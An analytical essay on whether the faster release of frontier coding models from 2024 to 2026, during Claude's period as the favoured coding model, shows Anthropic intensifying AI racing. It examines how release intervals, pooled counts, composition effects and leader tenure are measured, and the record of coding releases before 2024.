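# Release pace of frontier coding models, 2024 to 2026, as evidence of intensified AI racing

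## The claim and the background it needs

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies appeared to release new frontier models for writing software at a faster pace. For much of that period, many programmers considered Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, the best model for their work. Some observers connect the two and conclude that Anthropic intensified the race to build advanced AI.

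That conclusion would matter for any company, but especially for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 to put safety first. The founding thesis, as Dubach (2026) describes it in *Two Anthropics*, is roughly that the safety mission requires models at the frontier, and that a lab with such models can raise its rivals' standards. If the same models also push rivals to release sooner and test less, anyone deciding whether to work for such a company, fund it or copy it has to take that harm into account. Dubach cautions that although rival labs adopted similar safety frameworks, shared regulatory pressure could explain this without any influence from Anthropic. Likewise, labs that release faster after Claude pulls ahead may be reacting to Claude, or they may all be reacting to something else.

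People who worry about AI risk have argued over whether frontier releases intensify racing since at least March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The forum post *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* considers it unlikely that the model would bring OpenAI's next release forward, and holds that Anthropic's place at the frontier had improved OpenAI's safety research. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little", arguing that one more serious competitor gives OpenAI a reason to rush products out with less care. Both arguments rely mainly on how companies tend to behave. A dated record of releases can test some, but not all, of that reasoning.

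### Models, agents and two stages of training

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability at release is at or near the best anyone has reached. The term is relative, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells its coding products under the name Codex. Google builds the Gemini models, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, builds Grok. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

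Early on, programmers used these models to finish a line of code, or asked a chatbot for a snippet and pasted it into their editor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates the chatbot phase of the company's own engineering work to 2023–2025 and the coding agent phase that followed to 2025–2026. A coding agent is a model run in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. Given a bug report, the agent finds and edits the relevant files, runs the tests and, if they fail, reads the error message and tries again.

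Engineers call the program around a model a harness, and its quality can determine which product people prefer. One developer in News Anyway's *Claude Code vs Codex* (2026) judged Codex "far better" as a harness, citing its stability and how it manages long sessions. So a lead in coding may come from the model, the harness or the combination, and a company can improve its harness without releasing a new model.

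Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code, which takes a great deal of computing power and produces a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on examples of good answers, on human preferences, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Code suits reinforcement learning well, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. According to *OpenAI's Codex*, OpenAI made the model behind its 2025 coding agent by using reinforcement learning to optimise its existing model o3 for software engineering.

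A developer can post-train one base model several times and ship each result as a point release, an incremental version such as 5.2 after 5.1. A count of releases may therefore include several models built on the same base.

### Why coding became worth fighting over

AI labs compete on coding models mostly because companies pay for them. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimated that American enterprises spent $34.0 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 7.7 times the previous year's figure. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took $24.0 billion of that between them, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. By comparison, Menlo Ventures estimated that enterprises spent $37 billion on all generative AI in 2025.

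Payment records also support this. Ramp, a financial platform, tracks the spending of more than 85,000 American businesses. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending it could classify in October 2026, according to Inc. Russia. However, Ramp's chief economist, Kharazian, notes in the newsletter *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that 1% of firms account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab would therefore lose a lot of revenue if a modest number of heavy users left.

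Coding also has a strategic value that a customer service chatbot lacks, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that stronger coding skills were a step toward AI that can improve itself. An executive who believes that will treat being second in coding as worse than losing a product category.

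### How firm Claude's lead was

Four releases serve as markers of the lead, and people called each one a lead on somewhat different evidence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. That November, Menlo Ventures reported that Anthropic's share of the enterprise market had doubled from 12% to 24% while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 34%, as some companies switched from GPT-4 to a model they considered the state of the art (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those shares cover every business use, so they are only indirect evidence of a coding lead. Rojas writes that Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models ranked "at or near the top" from 2024 on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs from open-source projects. That wording means other developers' models may have ranked first for many weeks during that period.

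In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, and from then on the argument was about agents as much as models. According to Webnews' *Codex supera Claude Code*, an Italian summary of a How-To Geek article, many developers treated Claude Code as the reference point for much of 2025. OpenAI launched a competing agent, Codex, within three months of Claude Code's release.

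Claude 4 followed in May 2025. Two months later Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put Anthropic at 32% of enterprise usage, OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that invests in OpenAI, polled 100 executives at very large companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, and that OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models. Each investor found the company it had invested in ahead, but the samples and measures differ enough that both results could be honest. A third survey, by Enterprise Technology Research, still had OpenAI ahead in March 2026, by 56% to 48%. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* reports that the gap had been 41 points a year earlier and that the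 research firm credits coding assistants with much of Claude's rise. Claude could well have been the favourite for coding while OpenAI remained the larger supplier overall.

The evidence is broadest for the months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"* (2026) described Claude Code in January as "having a moment". *Codex CLI Competitive Position April 2026* (Vaughan, 2026), from a website about the rival product Codex, cites figures in which 46% of developers named Claude Code their most loved tool, compared with 19% for Cursor and 9% for GitHub Copilot. Among developers who regularly used agents, 71% used Claude Code. *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quotes an estimate by analyst Dylan Patel that Claude Code was writing 4% of the public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

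Even then, Claude Code's lead had limits. In the same January, Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) described using Claude Code for most coding but said Codex still excelled at complex, detail-heavy projects. OpenAI's new Codex desktop app was reported at the start of February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*), and Codex had 1.6 million users by early March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). According to Webnews, How-To Geek's writer had switched to Codex by the spring and held that it had overtaken Claude Code, citing steadier service, looser usage limits and complaints about Opus 4.6.

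By autumn OpenAI was "hot on its heels" by some measures, according to Mint, but the comparison depends on which measures are used. The growth and revenue figures in the table come from *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of enterprise spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | Rojas |
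| Share of Ramp's businesses that pay the company, September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | Kharazian |
| The same, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Inc. Russia |
| Developers using its coding agent, ZDNET poll of 138, September 2026 | three in four | just over a third | News Anyway |
| Growth of its coding agent in the four weeks to 10 August 2026 | 5.2% | 20.8% | Huxiu |
| Annualised revenue of the whole company, end of July 2026 | about $65 billion | over $40 billion | Huxiu |

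The ZDNET poll deserves little weight because its respondents volunteered. Huxiu also reports that Codex had 20 million weekly users in August, but OpenAI had by then merged Codex into ChatGPT, and some of those people probably use it for office work. Menlo's 2026 figures would be the most direct test, but Menlo assigns 70% of coding spending to Claude Code and Codex together without splitting it between them. The safest reading is that Anthropic still led in business revenue, while OpenAI had closed most of the gap in adoption and was adding users faster. "The years of Claude's coding lead" is therefore a fair description of mid-2024 to early 2026, but doubtful after that. If OpenAI's releases came faster in the summer of 2026, trying to catch up with Claude is a weaker explanation than it would have been a year earlier.

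### The inference in five premises

A coding-focused release here means a publicly available model that its developer presents mainly as an advance in writing software or in coding agents. Anyone who infers the verdict on Anthropic from a faster release pace must accept all of the following claims.

1. Intervals shortened. Fewer days passed between one coding-focused release and the next than in the years before 2024.
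2. Individual labs sped up. If all developers go on one timeline, the gaps shrink whenever a new company joins, even if no company releases any faster than it used to. This is a composition effect, and only the intervals within each lab can rule it out.
3. The timing follows Claude's lead. The labs sped up after Claude pulled ahead, and not before.
4. Rivalry with Anthropic caused it. Without Claude's lead, the other labs would have released more slowly than they did.
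5. Labs traded caution for speed. They gave up testing time or other safeguards in order to release sooner.

The fourth claim is counterfactual, so nobody can observe it directly, and other rivalries also matter. Despite its title, Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) attributes the "code red" that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared in December 2025 to pressure from Google. People were also describing a race before Claude took the lead. Contrary Research recalls the open letter of March 2023, fifteen months before the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which more than a thousand signatories described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race".

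A chain of five premises like this one is less likely to hold than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five about a 33% chance.

The first premise can also be true while the last is false. Suppose a lab spends 130 days training a model, 30 days on safety testing and 20 days on product work, so it releases a model every 180 days. For its next model, it skips pre-training and post-trains the old base, which takes 40 days. Safety testing and product work take as long as before. The interval halves to 90 days, but the new model gets as much safety testing as the old one.

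A lab can also cut safety testing without changing its release date. Suppose training overruns by 20 days and the lab cuts safety testing from 30 days to 10 to beat a rival. It still releases on day 180 as usual, so a list of release dates would not show that it gave up two thirds of its testing.

*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* argues that if OpenAI releases a model three months early, it has to take that time from pre-training, post-training, safety evaluation (including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) or product testing. It suggests that safety evaluation and product testing are more likely to be cut, because OpenAI would need the training stages to produce a better model than Claude 3. This worry was reasonable in early 2024, but it is less compelling for point releases, where a lab can skip the months of pre-training and still produce a better model.

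### Competition, faster release and racing

People who make the claim often conflate competition, faster release and racing. Competition means that developers want the same customers, and they can compete on price, usage limits or a better app without changing their release schedules. Faster release means shorter intervals between releases, whatever the reason. Racing is competition in which developers give up caution, such as testing time, to release sooner than rivals. Formal models of AI races focus on this same trade-off between safety and speed.

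Most of what journalists call the race to catch Claude is competition. The Decoder reports, for instance, that OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora to free computing power for other models while it was scrambling to catch up in coding. OpenAI sacrificed a product but took nothing from safety. Two years earlier, the Claude 3 post had named Sora as a project OpenAI could take resources from without cutting its safety work.

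Faster progress in capability is also different from more frequent releases. Models could improve faster with no change in how often labs release them, and labs could release more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd sees signs of an acceleration in capability "driven by Anthropic" but thinks it is too early to tell. His evidence is benchmark scores, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power.

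Other reporting offers evidence of racing in the strict sense. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) cites a warning from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. It also reports that Anthropic had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. According to *The race to catch Claude*, Anthropic's stated reason was that one company's safety pledges cannot survive if its rivals have no such constraints. In that case rivals put pressure on Anthropic, whereas the claim requires pressure in the opposite direction.

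## How release intervals are counted, and why published counts disagree

Although developers announce their models publicly, published figures for 2026 range from one new model every day and a half to one every three weeks. The investor Tunguz (2026) writes that labs ship two new models every three days. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts 17 major releases by five labs in the four quarters to June 2026, or one every 21 days. Both figures could be right, since they cover different models from different companies.

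Published counts also use two kinds of interval. A lab-level interval runs from one release to the next by the same developer, while a pooled interval runs from one release to the next by any developer. Most headlines about AI's accelerating pace use pooled intervals, but the claim about Anthropic depends on lab-level ones.

### What counts as a release

OpenAI's 2025 releases show how much the mean interval depends on which models are counted. A table published by the research organisation Epoch AI lists OpenAI releases on ten different days that year, from o3-mini on 31 January to GPT-5.2 on 11 December, with a mean interval of 35 days. A stricter count might leave out small models, models anyone can download, Pro versions of existing models, and the point releases 4.1, 5.1 and 5.2. That leaves GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, with a mean interval of about 80 days. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026)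 gives 52 days for the same company and year.

Leaving out small models gives odd results for Google. Epoch AI's table has only one large Gemini model in 2026 up to mid-August, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Google's other Gemini releases in that period were smaller models, named Flash and Flash-Lite. If these are excluded, Google had released nothing for six months by mid-August. Counting Flash but not Flash-Lite gives intervals of 89, 63 and 23 days, which looks like acceleration. The August model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, also scores higher on Epoch AI's index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so size is a poor guide to whether a model is at the frontier. Different treatment of Flash models may explain why Segreto finds that Google's interval widened in 2026 while SwiftAlerts describes a sprint in the second quarter.

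The choice of date matters just as much. In a second table, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a publication date of 5 December 2024 and a version release date of 17 December 2024. For its successor, o3, the dates are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025. The interval between the two models is therefore 15 days by publication date and 120 days by version release date. A company can announce a model months early to take attention away from a rival, which would look like a faster release if intervals were counted from announcement dates. For a claim about publicly available models, the sensible date is the first day the public could use the model.

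Previews complicate even that rule. Google released a preview of one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5 June 2025 and the stable version on 17 June. The identifiers of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same table both contain the word "preview". Counting from general availability would date Google's models later than when customers could first use them, but wouldn't affect the dates of models that OpenAI releases without a preview. A preview that anyone can use should therefore count as the release, and the stable version shouldn't count as another.

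Developers also release models in families. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on 9 July 2026. Counting them separately adds two intervals of zero days, which lower the mean and can lower the median. Segreto counts a same-day family as one release, and there is little reason to do otherwise.

Finally, the apparent change in pace depends on whether the intervals are averaged with a mean or a median. If we leave out the mini and Fast models, Epoch AI's table shows xAI releasing a version of Grok 2 in December 2024, Grok 3 in April 2025, Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.20 in February 2026, followed by three more models by mid-August. The two intervals that ended in 2025 were 118 and 91 days, so both their mean and their median are about 105. The four that ended in 2026 were 223, 59, 82 and 35 days, with a mean of 100 and a median of about 70. The mean interval therefore barely fell,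 while the median fell by about a third. The median describes a typical wait, but the mean better reflects the 223-day gap, so with this few intervals it is better to give both or to list the intervals themselves. The table also covers only models that Epoch AI has scored, so xAI may have released others in between.

### The published counts side by side

Segreto counts 67 flagship models released between 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 16 July 2026 by seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The investment firm ARK uses medians instead of means. SwiftAlerts counts releases by quarter for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and tries to exclude point releases. The widest of these counts is Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which a program compiled from a public tracker of ten labs.

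| Count | What the figure is | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK | Pooled median, days | 37.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 11 (early 2026) |
| Segreto | Pooled mean, days, flagships of seven labs | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to mid-July) |
| SwiftAlerts | Pooled mean, days, major models of five labs | – | – | – | 21 (year to June) |
| Keenable | Pooled mean, days, public language models of ten labs | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |

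The SwiftAlerts figure and Keenable's figure for 2026 are conversions from the number of releases.

All of these counts show shorter pooled intervals than in 2023, but they disagree widely on how much shorter. Segreto's mean interval fell by almost four fifths. SwiftAlerts lists 44 releases since the start of 2023, with an average of one every 34 days in the first ten quarters and one every 21 days in the last four, a fall of a bit more than a third. Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from point releases, since Segreto includes many of them and notes that labs stopped "saving everything for an annual flagship".

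The figures for individual labs are less dramatic. Segreto's mean interval between Anthropic releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. SwiftAlerts counts six major releases from Anthropic in the year to June 2026 (about one every 61 days), five from OpenAI (every 73 days), four from Google (every 91), two from DeepSeek (every 183) and none from Meta. It also reports that Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled over the whole period and OpenAI's more than doubled, while DeepSeek's stayed steady.

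Anthropic's recent interval is therefore 29 days by one count and 61 by SwiftAlerts'. SwiftAlerts' figure is longer because its window reaches back to July 2025, when Anthropic was releasing more slowly, and because its stricter rule removes some models. That rule isn't easy to reproduce. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, but its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are point releases under many definitions. Since it counts only six Anthropic releases in a year, adding one disputed model would cut the interval from 61 days to 52.

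The early lab-level figures are just as fragile. A mean interval of 103 days implies that OpenAI made only three or four counted releases in 2024, and Anthropic's 116 days implies about three. Only a large error could account for the whole fall from 116 days to 29, so it is fairly safe to say that the intervals shortened. I put much less weight on Segreto's observation that they halve every year.

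Meta's record shows how average release intervals can leave out a long gap. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both list no frontier release from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI's table lists Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, before either count ended, followed by version 1.1 on 9 July and version 1.2 on 5 August. Meta's intervals were therefore 368, 92 and 27 days. Until Muse Spark appeared, Meta's time without a release added nothing to any average, because an interval is counted only once the next release ends it. A lab that slows down or gives up drops out of the data, and the remaining labs make the industry look faster than it is. A fair count has to report the time since each lab's last release as well as its completed intervals.

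### Why the pooled interval falls when more labs join

If a lab releases a model every T days on average, its rate is 1/T releases per day. Over a long period of D days it makes D/T releases. Add up the releases of all the labs, divide D by the total, and D cancels out:

pooled interval = 1 ÷ (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ)

Four labs that each release every 48 days have a combined rate of 4/48 releases per day, or one every 12 days. If four more labs join on the same schedule, the rate rises to 8/48, or one every 6 days. Each lab still releases every 48 days, so the halving of the pooled interval is purely a composition effect.

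According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring 51 or more on its Intelligence Index until June 2026. Six weeks later, six labs did. Anyone counting releases above that score would have seen the pooled interval between releases shrink quickly, even if all six labs had kept to their usual schedules.

Segreto calls the fall in the industry's interval "largely a composition effect", which seems too strong given his own figures. When his lab-level intervals are put into the formula, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 55 days in 2024 and every 16 days in 2026. For all seven labs, the pooled interval fell from 29 days to 8, so the combined rate rose from about 0.034 releases per day to 0.125. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both in the count from the beginning, account for about half of that rise.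 New entrants can explain at most the other half, which also includes any speeding up by Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. These shares are approximate because the inputs are rounded averages.

Pooling labs' releases affects forecasts even more. Segreto's headline trend implies that the industry will release a frontier model every day by 2029. When he extrapolates from each lab's own record, Anthropic reaches that pace around 2031 and OpenAI, in his base case, in 2033.

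### How ARK's median could rise while the big labs sped up

ARK's pooled median interval rose from 13.5 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, even though Segreto's figures show OpenAI and Anthropic halving their intervals that year. Google also sped up, with two Gemini Pro releases in 2024 and five in 2025, according to Epoch AI's table.

One possible reason is that other labs slowed down. Suppose three labs each go from a release every 90 days to one every 60, while four others each go from every 60 days to every 120. Under the formula, the pooled interval rises from 10 days to 12, although three of the seven labs got much faster. Meta fits the second group, since Epoch AI's table lists Llama releases on four dates in 2024 and only Llama 4 in 2025.

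The other reason is that the formula holds for means but not for medians. If the four labs that each release every 48 days space their releases evenly, every pooled interval is 12 days, and so is the median. If all four release within the same week, the intervals might be 2, 2, 2 and 42 days. The mean is still 12, but the median is 2. A pooled median can therefore rise just because labs stop releasing in bunches. Epoch AI's table shows one such bunch in December 2024, with new models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and DeepSeek within 16 days.

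In Epoch AI's data, the median interval between release dates for larger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined fell from about a month in 2024 to two weeks in 2025, with each date counted once. Changes in how those three labs spaced their releases therefore don't seem to explain the rise ARK found. It more likely comes from the other labs in ARK's pool, or from ARK's choice of models. Either way, the rise is weak evidence that the leading labs slowed down in 2025.

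### How long a model stays on top

Leader tenure is how long a model keeps the top score on a chosen index before another model passes it. Minor releases that don't take the lead don't affect it, so researchers can avoid many arguments about which models to count. Epoch AI measures leader tenure with its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score for general capability.

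Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, and their median lead was about seven weeks. The longest leads after GPT-4's were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times" and concludes that competition has become much fiercer. A recount from Epoch AI's table as of 1 September 2026 also gives 17 changes at the top since GPT-4, but in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed between companies only nine times.

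| Company in the lead | From | Days | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
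| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | at least 84 | Claude Fable 5 |

The lead changes hands less often when counted by company than by model. The median completed lead is 78 days for a company and 48 days, or about seven weeks, for a model. OpenAI held the lead for almost three quarters of the time between the end of GPT-4's lead and 1 September 2026.

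Leads did not get much shorter after GPT-4's ended. Of the 16 completed leads since then, the first eight have a median of 47.5 days and the last eight a median of 48. The mean fell from 58 to 46 days because the three longest leads were among the first eight. Including Claude Fable 5's current lead, at 84 days so far, would raise the later mean. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from GPT-4's exceptional year-long lead at the start of the series.

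Several of these changes are also close to ties. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for each model is more than six points wide. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Published scores also change when an index is recalculated. In Epoch AI's July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5, by 161.29 points to 161.00. By September Epoch AI had recalculated the index and Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 points, which backdated a change of leader to 9 June. The 17 leaders in the July edition and the 17 in this recount therefore can't be exactly the same models. Artificial Analysis, using a different index, had already ranked Claude Fable 5 first from the day of its release. Globaia, which charts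 Epoch AI's index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 on top in November 2026 and gives GPT-4 a score of 122, about four points below its score in the September table.

A six-day difference in a release date can matter. The July edition gives o1 a lead of 98 days, which implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025. The September table says 31 March, which would make the lead 104 days and contradict Epoch AI's statement that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more.

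For a question about coding, though, the biggest problem is that the index measures general capability. No Claude model led it between September 2024 and June 2026, which was most of the period when many programmers preferred Claude. The index can also leave coding models unscored, which keeps them from taking the lead. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results to score a model, and its July table lists GPT-5-Codex, a model made for programmers that OpenAI released in September 2025, without a score.

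### Which measure suits the question

The lab-level interval is the right measure of whether OpenAI, Google, xAI or a Chinese lab sped up. It should cover only coding-focused releases, date each one from the first day the public could use it, and count a family of models released on the same day as one release. It should include point releases, because a company under pressure might well respond with one, but it should also be calculated without them. If the interval shortens both with and without point releases, the lab is releasing new models faster, but if it shortens only with them, the lab may just be releasing smaller updates.

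By that standard, the evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic is fairly good. Segreto's broad count and SwiftAlerts' narrower one differ on the size of the change, but both show these two labs speeding up. The evidence for Google depends on how one counts Flash models, and the evidence for xAI depends on whether one uses the mean or the median, so a list of dated releases is more useful than any average for those two labs.

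The pooled interval is still useful to anyone who has to keep up with all the labs at once, such as a company choosing a model or an outside group that tries to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities. A fall from 29 days to 8 makes that job harder even if no single lab is releasing models faster. Leader tenure is most useful for estimating how long a developer can expect to stay ahead, and the company-level version in the table above is better for this than the model-level one.

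Machine-compiled trackers are useful for little more than checking the overall direction. Keenable lists 223 releases, with the yearly number rising from 21 in 2023 to 84 in 2025, which agrees with smaller counts made by hand. But in its figures for new benchmark leaders, which come from a different index, the average gap falls from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rises to 28 by July 2026. Epoch AI's dates show no comparable fall. LM Market Cap's automated page *Model Release Velocity* gives an average of about 11 models a month over the last 12 months, but its monthly figures add up to 310, or about 26 a month. It also counts models as small as LFM3-1.7B, which is too small to compete with frontier models such as Claude.

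## The pace of coding releases before 2024

Showing that coding models now come out faster requires an earlier pace for comparison, and the record before 2024 is thin. It begins in 2021 with OpenAI's first Codex, which is different from the coding agent OpenAI launched under that name in 2025. From then until the end of 2023, labs announced about a dozen notable coding systems but never made some of them available to programmers.

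### Research systems and usable models

Codex was a descendant of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, trained on billions of lines of public code. Its release has three possible dates. On 29 June 2021, GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, an editor extension that ran on Codex, to a limited number of users (GitHub, 2021). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described the model in July. On 10 August, OpenAI began letting outside developers build on Codex in a private beta (OpenAI, 2021). August is the best date for the model itself, though a strict reading of "publicly available" would exclude a private beta.

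Google's sister company DeepMind first posted *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) on 2 February 2022, but the post is now dated 8 December, when the journal *Science* published the paper. For each contest problem, AlphaCode wrote an enormous number of programs, filtered and grouped them, and submitted ten. In simulated entries to ten programming contests, it did about as well as the median competitor. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) treats sampling on this scale as essential to the result. Generating so many programs would also have made AlphaCode expensive to sell.

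Wiggers (2022), in *DeepMind claims its new code-generating system is competitive with human programmers*, presented AlphaCode as a reply to Codex and described DeepMind as "not to be outdone". But *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) noted in December that AlphaCode was not available "as an API or otherwise". DeepMind had released only its dataset of problems and solutions. AlphaCode 2 used Google's Gemini model and, according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), significantly improved on the original AlphaCode. Google announced AlphaCode 2 alongside Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 but didn't release it either.

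Two usable models came out in March 2022. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 could insert code into the middle of a file, while earlier versions could only add to the end. OpenAI released it in beta, and the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates the release to 15 March. The software company Salesforce released *CodeGen* (2022), a family of models that anyone could download. A copy of its release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *CodeGen* gives only the month. In June, GitHub (2022) put Copilot on general sale, which gave programmers a new way to buy Codex but did not introduce a new model.

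GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, is the hardest release to classify. OpenAI presented it as a general model, so it isn't strictly a coding-focused release. But six days later OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex models, and it did so on 23 March, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Willison, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, called this a strategic misstep at a time when competition was "heating up". From then on, programmers who wanted OpenAI's best coding model used GPT-4. Excluding it would follow the definition but omit the most important coding model of the year, so the intervals below are given both with and without it.

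The other 2023 dates are firmer. ServiceNow (2023) announced StarCoder, built with the AI company Hugging Face, on 4 May. Nijkamp and Hayashi (2023), in *CodeGen2.5*, introduced the third version of Salesforce's CodeGen on 6 July. Code Llama followed on 24 August, according to Meta's *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023). Epoch AI's *DeepSeek Coder 33B* gives 2 November as the release date of the first coding model from DeepSeek, whose later models were far stronger. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, dates the preview of GPT-4 Turbo to 6 November.

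| Date | System | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2021 | Codex | OpenAI | Developers in a private beta |
| 2 February 2022 | AlphaCode | DeepMind | Nobody outside |
| 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | OpenAI | Developers, in beta |
| March 2022 | CodeGen | Salesforce | Anyone, by download |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Subscribers and some developers; all developers from July |
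| 4 May 2023 | StarCoder | ServiceNow and Hugging Face | Anyone, by download |
| May 2023 | CodeGen2 | Salesforce | Anyone, by download |
| 6 July 2023 | CodeGen2.5 | Salesforce | Anyone, by download |
| 24 August 2023 | Code Llama | Meta | Anyone, by download |
| 2 November 2023 | DeepSeek Coder | DeepSeek | Anyone, by download |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | Developers, in preview |
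| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Google DeepMind | Nobody outside |

### The intervals, and how few there are

Excluding the two AlphaCode systems leaves ten releases and nine pooled intervals. The missing days for CodeGen and CodeGen2 barely affect the means, because a mean interval depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of releases.

| Series | Number of intervals | Mean interval |
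|---|---|---|
| All ten releases, August 2021 to March 2023 | 3 | 194 days |
| All ten releases, March to November 2023 | 6 | 40 days |
| Without GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, August 2021 to May 2023 | 3 | about 210 days |
| Without GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, May to November 2023 | 4 | about 46 days |
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 273 days |
| OpenAI, without them | 1 | 217 days |
| Salesforce | 2 | about 240 days |

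The pooled interval fell by almost four fifths after GPT-4's release, whether or not the two general models are included. The median for March to November 2023 is also short, at between 43 and 50 days, depending on when in May Salesforce released CodeGen2. Segreto's mean of 38 days for 2023 and ARK's median of 37.5 days are close to these figures, although both counted different models.

With so few releases, the faster pace in 2023 could be partly luck. Labs made two of the ten releases in 2022 and seven in 2023. If nine releases fell at random across the two years, the second year would get seven or more about 9% of the time. The list also omits some code models, including Replit's and CodeGeeX, which appear in a comparison table that Salesforce published with CodeGen2.5. Adding models released within the same period could only shorten the pooled intervals, but it could increase or reduce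 the difference in pace between 2022 and 2023.

The pace of coding releases probably rose in 2023. Claude's coding lead can't have caused that rise, because the lead began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic was one of several companies already selling models in 2023, but its rivals weren't trying to catch up with it on coding.

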